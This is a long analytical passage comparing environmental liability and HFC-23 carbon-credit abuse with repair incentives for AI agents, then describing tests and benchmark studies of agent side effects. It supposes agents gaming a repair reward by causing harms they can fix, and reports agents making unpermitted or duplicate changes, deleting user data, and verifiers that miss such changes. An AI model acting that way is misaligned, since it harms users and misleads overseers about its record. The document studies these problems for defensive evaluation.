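The directive defines the baseline as the condition that "would have existed had the environmental damage not occurred", estimated from the best information available. This can differ from the condition before the damage. Desvousges and Lutz, in *Compensatory Restoration*, give the example of a chemical release in an unspoilt area in the 1940s. Highways and factories were later built there and would have reduced the wildlife anyway, so the polluter does not have to restore the area to its 1940s condition. A baseline set too high would overstate both the loss and the compensation. The baseline is one of the hardest things to settle because there is usually no record of how the area would have developed without the release.

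The legal baseline resembles the initial inaction baseline, except that it removes only the damage and leaves the rest of the polluter's activity in place. If a factory pollutes a river, the law compares the polluted river with a clean river beside a working factory, so the owner has no reason to demolish the factory to return to the baseline. Under the initial inaction baseline, the factory itself would count as a deviation.

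The law can make this distinction because legislators and officials have already decided which changes count as damage, through the rules they write and the permits they grant. The directive specifies the species and habitats it protects. It lets authorities disregard changes smaller than normal natural fluctuations, and it excludes harm to habitats if they identified the harm in advance and expressly allowed it. Superfund similarly excludes claims for natural resources if an environmental impact statement had identified the loss as irreversible and a permit authorised it. Neither law contains a general formula for separating damage from wanted results.

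### Restoring the site and replacing what was lost

For damage to water or to protected species and habitats, the directive requires up to three kinds of repair. *Primary remediation* returns the damaged site to its baseline, or as close to it as possible. If the site can't recover fully, *complementary remediation* provides similar benefits, at another site if necessary. *Compensatory remediation* makes up for what nature and people lose before recovery is complete. It consists of extra environmental improvements and does not include payments to members of the public.

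The duty is much weaker for land. The operator only has to ensure that the contamination no longer poses a significant risk to human health, and does not have to make up for the interim loss.

The operator proposes the repairs and the authority decides which to carry out, after inviting comments from the people affected and from the owners of any land involved. The criteria include cost, speed, the chance of success and the risk of further damage. The authority can accept a slower or less complete restoration if the operator compensates by doing more elsewhere. It can also end the work early if no significant risk remains and the cost of going further would be out of proportion to the benefit.

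If the operator refuses to act or nobody can identify it, the authority may do the work itself as a last resort. It then has five years to start recovering its costs. People affected by the damage, and environmental groups, can ask the authority to act and can challenge its decision in court.

American oil-spill rules put *trustees*, officials who act for the public, in charge of planning the repair. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restoration Planning Phase*, trustees must compare several ways of restoring the site, including leaving nature to recover without help. They publish a draft plan for comment, and the plan must specify how they will judge success and when the polluter will have done enough. This makes it harder for a polluter to make a superficial repair and call it finished.

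Under Superfund, a company that ignores a clean-up order without sufficient cause can owe punitive damages of one to three times what its refusal costs the government's clean-up fund, in addition to that cost. If the fund spends $1 million because of the refusal, the company may owe $2 million to $4 million in total. Trustees who recover money for damaged natural resources may use it only to restore or replace those resources.

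### Calculating the interim loss

*Habitat equivalency analysis* calculates how much new habitat would make up for an interim loss. It measures habitat in hectare-years, where one hectare-year is what a healthy hectare provides in a year. It discounts later years because people prefer benefits sooner. Desvousges and Lutz report that the American rules recommend a discount rate of 3% a year.

Suppose a spill destroys everything that ten hectares of wetland provide in years 0, 1 and 2, after which the wetland is fully restored. The discounted loss is

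10 × (1 + 1/1.03 + 1/1.03²) = 29.1 hectare-years

The polluter can improve poor land nearby, and each hectare improved will gain half the benefits of a healthy wetland from year 3 to year 22. The discounted gain per hectare is

0.5 × (1/1.03³ + 1/1.03⁴ + … + 1/1.03²²) = 7.0 hectare-years

Dividing 29.1 by 7.0 gives about 4.2, so the polluter has to improve 4.2 hectares as well as restore the original ten. Discounting raises the extra area from 3 hectares to 4.2 because the loss comes early and most of the gain comes late.

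The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table below changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Hectares owed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| The wetland would have lost half its benefits anyway | 2.1 |
| The improvements start ten years later | 5.6 |
| One improvement project in four fails completely | 5.5 |
| The wetland never recovers | 49 |

The last row includes both complementary and compensatory remediation. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a permanent loss counts as much as about 34 undiscounted years of loss.

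The method works only if the new habitat provides benefits of the same type and quality as the old one. Desvousges and Lutz point out that it also assumes, without measuring people's preferences, that they want the same benefits as compensation. When the two habitats are not comparable, the American rules allow trustees to compare the monetary values of the loss and the gain.

In either case, the polluter pays for the replacement project. Under an older set of American rules, the polluter instead paid the value of what people lost. Desvousges and Lutz note that the polluter pays less under the newer approach if the project costs less than the lost benefits were worth, and more if it costs more.

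### Prevention and the cost of repair

A polluter that had to pay only for restoring the site would pay nothing for the harm done before the site recovered, and it would gain by delaying. If restoring the wetland costs €1 million, waiting a year saves about €29,000 at a 3% discount rate. If the polluter must also compensate for the interim loss, the same delay adds about 1.3 hectares to the replacement project. The delay then costs more than it saves if improving each hectare costs more than about €22,000.

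A company that doesn't have to compensate for the interim loss also has less reason to prevent damage. Suppose a storage tank has a 10% chance of leaking, and a €30,000 liner would reduce this to 2%. A leak would cost €200,000 for restoration and another €200,000 to replace the interim loss. If the company is liable for both, the liner reduces its expected liability by €32,000, so fitting it saves money. If the company is liable only for restoration, the reduction is €16,000 and it has no financial reason to fit the liner, even though the liner is worth more than it costs when the public's losses are included.

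Repair is sometimes better than prevention. If a new technique reduced the whole cost of a leak to €100,000, including the interim loss, the liner would save only €8,000. It would then be cheaper to risk a leak and repair it. Economists such as Tim Friehe and Eric Langlais therefore study prevention and clean-up together. A company that bears the full cost of both has a reason to choose the cheapest combination.

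If liability depends on fault, a company that took proper care before an accident owes nothing afterwards, so it has no financial reason to clean up unless another rule requires it. The directive avoids this problem for the hazardous activities it lists by making operators liable even when they are not at fault. The same problem would arise if a designer penalized an AI agent only for careless harm, because the agent would gain nothing by repairing harm it caused despite taking care.

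Repair can also attract more attention than prevention because it is easier to see. Bull, Sonter and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the “avoided” biodiversity impacts associated with economic development*, observe that policies on development projects usually rank avoiding damage above compensating for it, but in practice compensation often gets far more priority and scrutiny. They attribute this largely to the lack of a standard way to measure damage that did not happen. Similarly, an overseer who can count the vases an AI agent mends cannot easily count those it took care not to break.

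### Polluters who cannot pay

A polluter can't pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, because a court judgment can't take anything more from someone who has nothing left. It also weakens the polluter's incentive to prevent accidents. If the company with the tank has assets of only €100,000, a leak costs the company at most €100,000, however much damage the leak does. The liner then saves the company an average of €8,000, so it doesn't buy the liner even though it is legally liable for the full €400,000.

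The Commission's evaluation found cases in a substantial number of member states where polluters could not pay. In Bulgaria, the operator of a leaking tank of trichloroethane cooperated at first but then became insolvent, and the authorities applied to the bankruptcy court for about €8.6 million. In Finland, the government spent €100 million protecting lakes near a nickel and zinc mine whose operator had become insolvent. The directive does not make parent companies liable, so a corporate group can put its polluting business in a subsidiary with few assets and let it go bankrupt if it causes damage.

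One remedy is to secure the money before the activity begins. The US Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to post a bond before they get a mining permit. The bond must cover what it would cost the regulator to restore the land, and the regulator releases the bond in stages as the company completes the work. This gives the company a reason to finish the repair without letting it profit from it.

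Insurance can also restore a company's incentive to prevent damage. An insurer that had to pay €400,000 for a leak would have to charge at least €40,000 to cover its average loss from an unlined tank, but only €8,000 for a lined one. The difference is more than the liner costs, so even a company with few assets would fit one if it had to buy insurance and the insurer checked the tank.

The directive only requires member states to encourage financial security. Czechia, Spain, Portugal and Slovakia have made it compulsory for some operators, and Ireland has a hybrid system. Spain gives operators a free online tool that estimates their risks and shows how safety measures would change their insurance premiums. But the European Commission found that some operators in Portugal and Slovakia became insolvent and left the public to pay part of the bill. In Italy, where cover is voluntary, 0.45% of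 operators bought environmental insurance in 2021.

Weak enforcement also reduces demand for insurance, because companies have little reason to insure against a duty that authorities rarely enforce. A leading insurer in Slovenia considered offering cover for liabilities under the directive, but postponed the idea in 2019 because too few businesses wanted it.

### What the directive has achieved

The Commission's evaluation, published in July 2026, concluded that the directive sets a high standard of repair but that authorities rarely apply it in full. Member states reported 1,388 cases of damage or imminent damage in the first six years and 599 in the next eight years and eight months. Changes in reporting explain part of the fall. Hungary's count, for example, fell from 563 to 15 after it began screening cases more strictly and reported only those since 2019. But the totals are still low,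 with five countries reporting no cases in the whole period and another ten reporting between one and five.

Far more damage occurs than these figures suggest. Danish municipalities recorded 3,114 incidents of environmental damage in about three years, while Denmark has reported one case under the directive since 2008. In Finland, researchers examined 627 incidents and thought only three plausibly qualified. Many incidents are too small for the directive, which covers only significant damage, but some countries also set a higher threshold than the directive does. Denmark, for example, requires water damage to last at least a year, which the directive does not.

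Even when authorities have applied the directive, they have seldom required polluters to compensate for the interim loss. In the vast majority of water and wildlife cases, operators carried out only primary remediation. The Commission suspects that the authorities lack expertise and that the cost discourages them. French officials estimated in 2010 that repairing the damage from a fire at a pesticide factory would cost about €10,000 under ordinary national law and €4 million under the directive. Because the directive can cost them so much more, operators often argue that it does not apply.

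Another problem is that the directive requires no compensation for interim loss when land is damaged, and land damage is the most common kind. Member states reported 364 cases of it in the second period, compared with 192 of water damage and 145 of damage to protected species and habitats.

An Italian case shows that authorities can apply the full standard. Someone had deliberately discharged industrial solvents, which contaminated almost 14 square kilometres of groundwater. The deep groundwater could not be restored, so the authorities required measures to clean up polluted water elsewhere in the region and protect other water sources. The work is still under way.

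The Commission could not determine how much damage the directive has prevented. Operators have taken more precautions since it came into force, but permit rules also became stricter over the same period, and no data separate the directive's effect from theirs. There is therefore stronger evidence that authorities underuse the duty to repair than that the duty makes operators more careful.

The Commission also questioned whether a deliberate polluter should carry out the repair, since the authorities can hardly rely on it to cooperate honestly. The directive lets authorities take over the repair only as a last resort. When an AI agent may have caused harm on purpose, it would probably be safer to have a person or a different agent make the repair by default.

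### Applying the law's approach to AI agents

The law requires a polluter to contain the damage at once but to get approval before repairing it, and the same order would suit an AI agent. The designer could also set the criteria for a successful repair in advance, as American trustees do. But Europe's experience suggests that an overseer may leave out the interim loss because it is hard to calculate, and the penalty would then be too low.

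The comparison fails where the law depends on money, because fines, bonds and insurance influence people and companies that own assets and want to keep them, and an agent normally owns nothing. Deducting points from its reward changes how training adjusts the model but raises no money to restore a user's deleted files. The company that builds or runs the agent therefore has to be liable for the damage. It can buy insurance or post a bond, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to train and supervise the agent well. It could also avoid paying as polluters do, by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

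A cap on an agent's penalty has an effect similar to insolvency. Once the agent reaches the cap, it loses nothing more by doing further damage, like a company whose debts exceed its assets. The unreachability measure had this flaw. Without a cap, an agent cannot become insolvent, because the designer can deduct as many points as they like.

Legal liability also works over much longer periods. A company can read the law and change its conduct before anything goes wrong, and it may still be liable under the directive up to 30 years after the event that caused the damage. A penalty affects a model only if the developer trains the model on it or tells the model about it. By the time a slow harm comes to light, the developer may have retired the model that caused it, leaving only the company to pay.

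## What happened where those who cause harm were paid to repair it

Environmental law makes polluters pay for repairs, but some schemes have paid companies to clean up their own pollution, sometimes far more than the clean-up cost. The best-documented case concerns HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as waste.

### Credits worth more than the product

Plants that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon, unavoidably make some HFC-23 too. *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2006) gives the usual amount as 1.5 to 4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Officials at the time counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most large producers in richer countries had voluntarily begun to capture and destroy the gas, but those in developing countries released all of it.

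The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, paid polluters in developing countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. Richer countries and their companies could buy the credit and emit a tonne themselves, so a credit for a reduction that never happened raised total emissions.

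Wara calculated what a typical plant could earn for each kilogram of refrigerant, at a price of €9 per credit:

0.03 kg of HFC-23 × 11,700 = 351 kg of carbon dioxide = 0.351 credits

0.351 × €9 = €3.16

Destroying the gas cost about €0.09, and the refrigerant sold for about €1.60. The plant made nearly twice as much from the credits as from its product. If it could make a kilogram of refrigerant for less than €3.07, it would have profited even if it had thrown the refrigerant away. In the earlier formula for a break-and-repair cycle, the bonus was about 35 times the cost of the repair, and the charge for the harm was zero.

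Officials foresaw the problem and set two limits. A plant could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual total between 2000 and 2004. The amount of HFC-23 it could claim per tonne of refrigerant could not exceed 3% or its lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was lower. Plants too new to have a record from that period could not take part.

The price was still far above the cost. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, while richer countries would probably pay €250 million to €750 million a year for two-thirds of it. China taxed the revenue at 65%, so its plants kept about €1.10 of each €3.16. The scheme also gave governments a reason not to regulate. Wara pointed out that China could have ordered the plants to destroy the gas, but the plants would then have lost their eligibility for credits.

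### How the plants responded

Wara described his evidence that plants exploited the scheme as circumstantial. Refrigerant output at participating plants grew by 50% during the baseline years, compared with a forecast of 33%. Extra output in those years raised the limit on later credits. But the plants may simply have been meeting demand, and Wara thought it impossible to tell from public information. He also noted that their average waste rate, 2.99%, was suspiciously close to the 3% limit. This is weaker evidence because the rates of individual plants varied widely.

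Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the rules, provided a better test using later data from 163 monitoring reports. Before the scheme, waste rates had varied considerably at many plants. Once credits were available, most plants kept their rates at or just above the highest level that earned credits.

A small difference in the waste rate was worth a lot of money. A plant making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year would produce 100 more tonnes of HFC-23 at a waste rate of 3% than at 2%. At €9 per credit, destroying those 100 tonnes would bring in about €10.5 million and cost about €0.3 million.

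The most telling evidence came from two plants, one in Mexico and one in China, that reached their annual production limit early and kept working. For one monitoring period each, they could earn no credits however much HFC-23 they made, and both made much less of it per tonne of refrigerant. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”* reports that the Chinese plant's HFC-23 averaged 1.1% of its refrigerant output over five months, while that output stayed in its usual range. The plant's lowest annual rate before the scheme had been 1.64%.

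Comparing each plant with itself rules out many other explanations, such as differences in equipment. But there were only two such plants, and the panel noted that waste rates also change with a plant's workload and the age of its catalyst.

Credits also affected when plants ran. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, then cut production or shut down, and restarted on the first day of the next crediting year. The panel counted twelve plants that stopped at the limit, two that stayed below it and six that exceeded it. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) concluded that the scheme's rules were the main influence on how much refrigerant the plants made. A plant that stops at its limit has clearly responded to the credits, but it might have sold the same amount over the year without them.

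Some operators did not earn all the money they could have. Waste rates at three plants were sometimes above and sometimes below the creditable level, and for several years two plants produced less refrigerant than the amount eligible for credits. Another plant had a low waste rate in its first monitoring report and a rate above the creditable level in every later one. Carbon Market Watch suggested that the plant's operators had noticed the incentive only after the first report.

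### More waste without more product

The clearest abuse happened in Russia, under a related Kyoto scheme called Joint Implementation. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports a finding by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss that plants there produced far more waste HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas, after crediting began in 2008. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011, then produced waste gas at unprecedented levels.

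*Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (Physics Today, 2015) reports that the plants did not make correspondingly more of their main products, so higher demand for refrigerant cannot explain the extra waste gas. Together with the timing, this is strong evidence that the plants made the gas so they could be paid to destroy it.

In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably did not represent additional reductions. They estimated that using those credits may have allowed about 600 million tonnes of extra emissions. Plants that made waste on purpose accounted for less than half of this, because projects that would have gone ahead without credits also earned them.

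### Tightening the rules

Carbon Market Watch proposed limiting the creditable waste rate to 0.2%. Because this was far below any rate the plants could achieve, making extra waste would earn them no extra credits. The group estimated that a plant that already had the equipment would still gain by destroying the gas at a credit price of $1.

The UN's advisers preferred higher limits. According to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues* (2011), in May 2011 they offered a choice of 1% or 1.4% and proposed basing the production limit on a plant's average past output instead of its maximum. A later version of the proposal set the rate at 1%, or 1.2% for plants that also destroyed HFC-23 from production lines too new to earn credits.

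The CDM Methodologies Panel recognised in *Approaches for AM0001* that this exception could have created the same problem again. In its example, a plant makes 30,000 tonnes of refrigerant on old lines and 2,000 tonnes on a new one. The higher rate would earn the plant 702,000 extra credits a year, but the plant qualifies only if it destroys waste gas from the new line equivalent to at least 702,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At a waste rate of 2%, the new line produces the equivalent of only 468,000 tonnes, but the plant could qualify by raising that line's waste rate to 3%. The panel therefore proposed a minimum size for the new lines and a deduction for any of their gas that escaped.

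The final revision cut the credits for HFC-23 by two-thirds, according to PR Newswire's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue*, a press release from critics of the scheme. But the revision did not apply to projects until their current crediting periods ended, so most of them kept earning credits under the old rules.

The European Union instead closed the main market for HFC-23 credits. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned the credits from the EU's carbon market from 2013, with a few months' grace for those from earlier reductions. The European Commission argued that the high returns encouraged plants to make as much refrigerant as the rules allowed, and that the plants had already earned enough to pay for destroying the gas themselves.

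### What the payments achieved

Defenders of the scheme point out that the limits also left some real reductions unpaid. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism*, studied 12 projects in China and Mexico that earned credits for destroying about 41,500 tonnes of HFC-23 between 2006 and 2013. They compared two errors, which were credits for gas the plants would not have released anyway and real reductions that earned no credit. The result depends on what the plants would have emitted without the scheme:

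| Assumed emissions without credits | Credited but not a real reduction (tonnes of HFC-23) | Real reduction but not credited (tonnes of HFC-23) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants gradually start destroying the gas anyway | 11,484 | 3,507 |
| Modest growth until 2008, then none | 5,926 | 5,941 |
| Continued growth and no destruction | 187 | 34,187 |

Munnings and colleagues consider the middle row the most likely and conclude that the two errors roughly cancelled out. But that row depends on one expert's view of how fast emissions at a plant might grow, and the results in the other two rows are very different. The incentive may still have done harm even if the errors cancelled out. They calculate that, with the same growth but no manipulation of the baseline, the scheme would have cut emissions by about 5,100 tonnes of HFC-23 more than it gave credit for.

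Atmospheric measurements give the defenders better support. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) reports that global emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, and attributes the fall to the CDM and to cuts in developed countries. Emissions rose again as the payments ended, reaching 14,500 tonnes in 2014. Much of the rise probably came from new plants, but Stanley and colleagues think that some existing plants also switched off their equipment. Those plants could afford to keep it running, as the Commission had said, but if the Commission expected all of them to do so, it was wrong.

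Governments then moved from paying producers to destroy HFC-23 to requiring them to do so. China reported that it was destroying 98% of its HFC-23 by 2017, and India ordered its producers to destroy all of theirs. These measures should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but emissions reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018.

Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has required its parties to destroy the gas as far as practicable. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) found in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* that emissions peaked at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fell to about 14,000 in 2023. That was still about five times what countries had reported for 2021. Unknown sources may explain part of the gap, but Adam and colleagues think plants are probably destroying less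 than governments report.

The payments therefore seem to have led plants to destroy some gas they would otherwise have released. They also came with monitoring, because a plant had to document each tonne it destroyed to earn credits. A duty to destroy the gas gives a plant no reason to make more of it, but the measurements suggest that without independent checks, plants may still release much of it. Munnings and colleagues suggest paying directly for the destruction equipment. If the payment covered only the equipment's cost, a plant would gain nothing by making more gas.

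### Biodiversity offsets

Biodiversity offsets let a developer destroy habitat in return for improving biodiversity elsewhere. The developer usually loses money on the offset, so it has no reason to destroy habitat just to replace it. The danger is that the developer gets permission to do harm in return for a cheap offset with little real benefit.

A developer can offset damage by creating new habitat or by protecting existing habitat that would otherwise have disappeared. The gain from protection depends on how much habitat is assumed to be lost without it. Martine Maron and colleagues showed in 2015 how this assumption can generate credit for protection that makes no difference.

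Suppose a developer clears 100 hectares of woodland and protects 180 hectares elsewhere. If the rules use a 4% annual rate of decline for unprotected woodland, 56% of the 180 hectares would be expected to disappear within 20 years without protection. The developer therefore receives credit for saving about 100 hectares, which officially cancels the loss. If the true rate of decline is 0.5% a year, protection saves only about 17 hectares, and if nobody was going to clear the woodland, it saves none.

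Even with an accurate baseline, the woodland shrinks from 280 hectares to 180. The offset makes up for the loss only when compared with a future in which woodland keeps disappearing. An AI agent would face the same incentive if it earned reward for preventing damage that its overseer wrongly expected, for example by guarding a vase that nobody was going to break.

Offset rules often multiply area by a score for the habitat's quality, so small changes in the scores can greatly change how much land a developer must improve. Suppose a developer clears 100 hectares of woodland that scores 0.6 per hectare, and the offset will raise the score of other land by 0.2 per hectare. The developer then owes 300 hectares. If it persuades the assessor to change the first figure to 0.5 and the second to 0.3, it owes only 167. Both changes might fall within the range of honest disagreement, but the developer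 has a reason to argue for them, and nobody argues for the wildlife unless the regulator or a conservation group does.

Regulators use *multipliers* to allow for failure and delay, as habitat equivalency analysis does. If half of all restoration projects fail and the rest take 20 years to mature, the developer would have to restore 3.6 hectares for each hectare it destroys, at the same 3% discount rate. The multiplier works on average if projects fail independently, but not if one drought kills them all. It also doesn't correct a false baseline, because protecting ten times as much woodland that nobody was going to clear still saves nothing.

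### Hospitals and surgical complications

An American hospital that causes a complication during surgery may earn more by treating it. Sunil Eappen and colleagues measured this effect in *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (2013), using 2010 records from a non-profit group of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. The study covered nearly 35,000 surgical patients, according to Infection Control Today's *Study Examines Relationship Between Occurrence of Surgical Complications and Hospital Finances* (2013).

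The hospitals' profit margin was 330% higher on privately insured patients who had a surgical complication than on those who did not. For patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, the difference was 190%. Harvard Gazette's *Patients with surgical complications provide greater hospital profit margins* (2013) quotes Eappen's conclusion that the health system "perversely penalized" hospitals for reducing harm. For patients who paid for themselves or had Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, a complication lowered the margin.

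This is evidence that harm was profitable, but the study did not test whether hospitals harmed patients deliberately. It also doesn't show that complications caused the whole difference in margins, since patients who developed them may have been sicker and needed more treatment anyway. Neglect is a more plausible danger than deliberate harm, because a hospital that would lose money by preventing complications has less reason to pay for prevention, even if all its surgeons are trying to avoid complications.

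Medicare had already stopped paying extra for a short list of hospital-acquired conditions in October 2008. Complications among Medicare patients were still associated with higher margins in 2010, so the change had not removed the incentive in these hospitals. A fall in the listed conditions would not have proved that hospitals had been causing them for money, because hospitals might have spent more on prevention or recorded fewer complications once recording them brought in less money.

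### When payment led to abuse

The size of the payment seems to have mattered a great deal. Two other industries could earn credits for destroying a waste gas, in their case nitrous oxide. Wara's figures, at €9 per credit, show how much a tonne of each product could bring in:

| Product | Waste gas per tonne of product | Value of credits per tonne of product |
|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22 refrigerant | 30 kg of HFC-23 | about €3,160 |
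| Adipic acid, used to make nylon | 264 kg of nitrous oxide | about €737 |
| Nitric acid, used to make fertilizer | 9.5 kg of nitrous oxide | about €27 |

The credits for HFC-23 were worth about twice as much as the refrigerant. The credits for adipic acid were worth less than the acid, which sold for roughly €930 to €1,050 a tonne, and Wara did not expect anyone to make it just for the credits. But the European Commission found that the high returns shifted production from the EU to plants abroad that could earn credits.

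Of the three industries, nitric acid plants had the least to gain. Kollmuss and colleagues examined the six largest project types under Joint Implementation and found that only the nitric acid projects had high environmental integrity overall. Three industries are too few to show that the size of the payment caused the difference, and the rules also differed between them.

Producers' control over the harm also mattered. They could make more HFC-23, a waste gas, by changing how they ran their plants, and releasing it cost them nothing. The abuse went furthest in Russia, where projects dropped their safeguards. Under the CDM, plants still aimed for the maximum output and waste allowed, but the limits kept them from earning more credits by making gas beyond that.

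A hospital has much less freedom of this kind. Deliberately injuring a patient is a crime and violates the professional duties of everyone involved, and the surgeon who did it might gain nothing from the hospital's higher margin. An AI agent that receives a repair bonus may have none of these restraints unless its designer supplies them. It would be more like the Russian plants, especially if it can choose how much to break and its overseer counts only the repairs.

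## Testing a repair incentive

The repair rate, the share of its own harms that an agent repairs, can be a misleading measure of a repair incentive. An agent can raise its rate by causing more harms that are easy to repair, so the rate can rise while results get worse.

This table uses invented figures to compare two agents that differ only in whether training rewarded repair. A harm lasts one hour if the agent repairs it, and 24 hours if a person has to find and fix it.

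| Per 1,000 tasks (invented figures) | No repair reward | Repair reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harms caused | 10 | 60 |
| Harms repaired | 5 | 54 |
| Repair rate | 50% | 90% |
| Harms left unrepaired | 5 | 6 |
| Total hours of harm | 125 | 198 |

The reward raised the repair rate from 50% to 90%, but it also made the agent cause six times as many harms. Slightly more harm remained at the end, and people experienced 58% more hours of harm. The rewarded agent caused 50 more harms and repaired 49 more than the unrewarded agent, which is consistent with a break-and-repair cycle.

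Counting only the harm left at the end would not reveal the problem either. With 1,000 tasks per agent, a difference between 5 and 6 could easily be due to chance, and a tester would need about 86,000 tasks each for an 80% chance of detecting it. The difference between 10 and 60 is clear after 1,000 tasks.

### Training a matched agent

To find out what the reward did, the tester needs a second agent trained without it. Both agents should start from the same model and get the same tasks, amount of training and penalty for causing harm. As with Abbasloo and Cheng's check on first-answer accuracy, comparing the agent with its earlier version isn't enough, because general improvement during training could hide a rise in harms.

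If the incentive is a standing charge, there is no separate reward to remove. The tester can instead penalize the matched agent for all the expected future harm as soon as it causes the harm, and refund none of the penalty if it makes a repair. The tester should also train each version several times, since two runs with identical rewards can produce different agents.

### Counting harms per opportunity

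The tester should divide the number of harms by the number of chances to cause them, since an agent can break a vase only where there is one. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unpermitted changes in 22.1% of runs where the item was part of a series or thread, and in 9.4% where it stood alone. An agent tested on more recurring meetings would therefore look more harmful even if it were just as careful. The tester should list the chances to cause harm before the test and give both agents the same ones. If an agent could add to the list, for instance by finding a password to another database, it could lower its harm rate by creating chances it doesn't use.

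A tester has to count harms from a log of everything the agent changed, because a harm the agent has fully repaired doesn't show in the final state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses such a log, but its rule would treat restoring a wrongly deleted meeting as another unpermitted change. The tester therefore has to label each change as a harm, a repair or neither. The log should also record when each harm began and ended, so the tester can calculate the interim loss.

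### Side effects that checkers miss

Benchmarks often check an agent's work with a program, which can miss side effects. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined the checkers of two benchmarks. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps, and in WorkArena they fill in forms and order items in business software.

Abrich edited correct solutions to the tasks by hand. Some edits left out work or entered a wrong value, and others added a change nobody had requested. A separate inspection of the stored data showed what each edited run had done.

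The checkers rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the other 9 were correct because the omitted field already held the right value. But they often accepted unrequested changes. Repeating the last action added something to the data in 15 of 48 AppWorld tasks, and the checker passed 6 of those 15. One task is to ask coworkers to pay their share of a dinner, and the checker accepted a run in which the agent asked one of them twice.

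WorkArena's checker passed all 36 runs in which Abrich filled in an extra field. A script on the page sets a flag when a field outside the task changes, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the checker reads it. Checking after every entry caught extra fields that were filled in first, but all 8 runs in which the extra field was a text or reference field filled in last still passed.

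Both gaps were easy to close. Counting the new records in AppWorld exposed all six duplicates, and storing WorkArena's flag outside the page exposed all 12 extra entries in a further test. Neither change led the checker to reject a correct run.

Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checkers' code, and 48 of the 84 planned WorkArena comparisons could not be completed. The counts therefore show that the checkers have gaps, but not how often agents make changes that the checkers miss. But three published training methods calculate rewards from AppWorld's tests on a set of tasks that includes the dinner task, so they would give full reward to an agent that sent the duplicate request. An overseer that used such a checker and also rewarded the agent for cancelling the duplicate would be rewarding the repair of a harm it had never penalized. Abrich proposes training one agent on the original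 tests and another on the corrected ones, then counting duplicates, but has not yet run this experiment.

A checker that looks only for familiar kinds of harm has a similar weakness. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied AppWorld agents whose code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. They compared copies of the databases from before the failure, just after it and at the end of the run. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent did further harm. It repeated an earlier change in 20 of those 30, deleted the user's data in 4 and made a wrong new change in 6. A rule that searched for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications in the wider sample but only 41% of all harm.

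The database comparison was also faulty. At first it skipped large tables, so it missed every change to shopping carts. A tester can look for such faults by planting three known cases: a harm left alone, a harm followed by a full repair, and a harm followed by a repair that only looks complete. The system should record one harm caused in each case, and one harm remaining in the first and third.

### Noticing a harm and repairing it

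Trofimov and Novikov found that 49 of 51 harmful recoveries left the harm in place at the end. Most of their sample came from a shopping app and a few agent setups, but the result suggests that a repair incentive could do a lot of good. An agent may leave a harm alone because it has no reason to repair it, doesn't know how, or hasn't noticed it, and a test should distinguish between these causes.

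Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied noticing a failure separately from repairing it. They had AI agents write programs to play three games, manage a simulated online service and compile a daily report in AppWorld. In many of the programs, the agents included checks meant to detect when something had gone wrong. Cao and colleagues then left the programs to run alone and changed the programs' surroundings. In a submarine game, for example, the divers that the program was supposed to rescue began to swim away from it. A program counted as failing if its performance fell below half its original level.

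The main agent was OpenAI's Codex. Its checks missed 52% of failures in the submarine game, 55% in another arcade game, 64% in the online service and 89% in AppWorld. They caught every failure only in a survival game, which had just eight. But when Cao and colleagues called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired most of the failures its checks had missed: 69 of 77 in the submarine game, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld.

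Codex could also write better checks. When it was told in its instructions that only an alarm would call it back, its checks missed 6% of failures in the submarine game, down from 69%, and 0% in AppWorld, down from 95%. Three open models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

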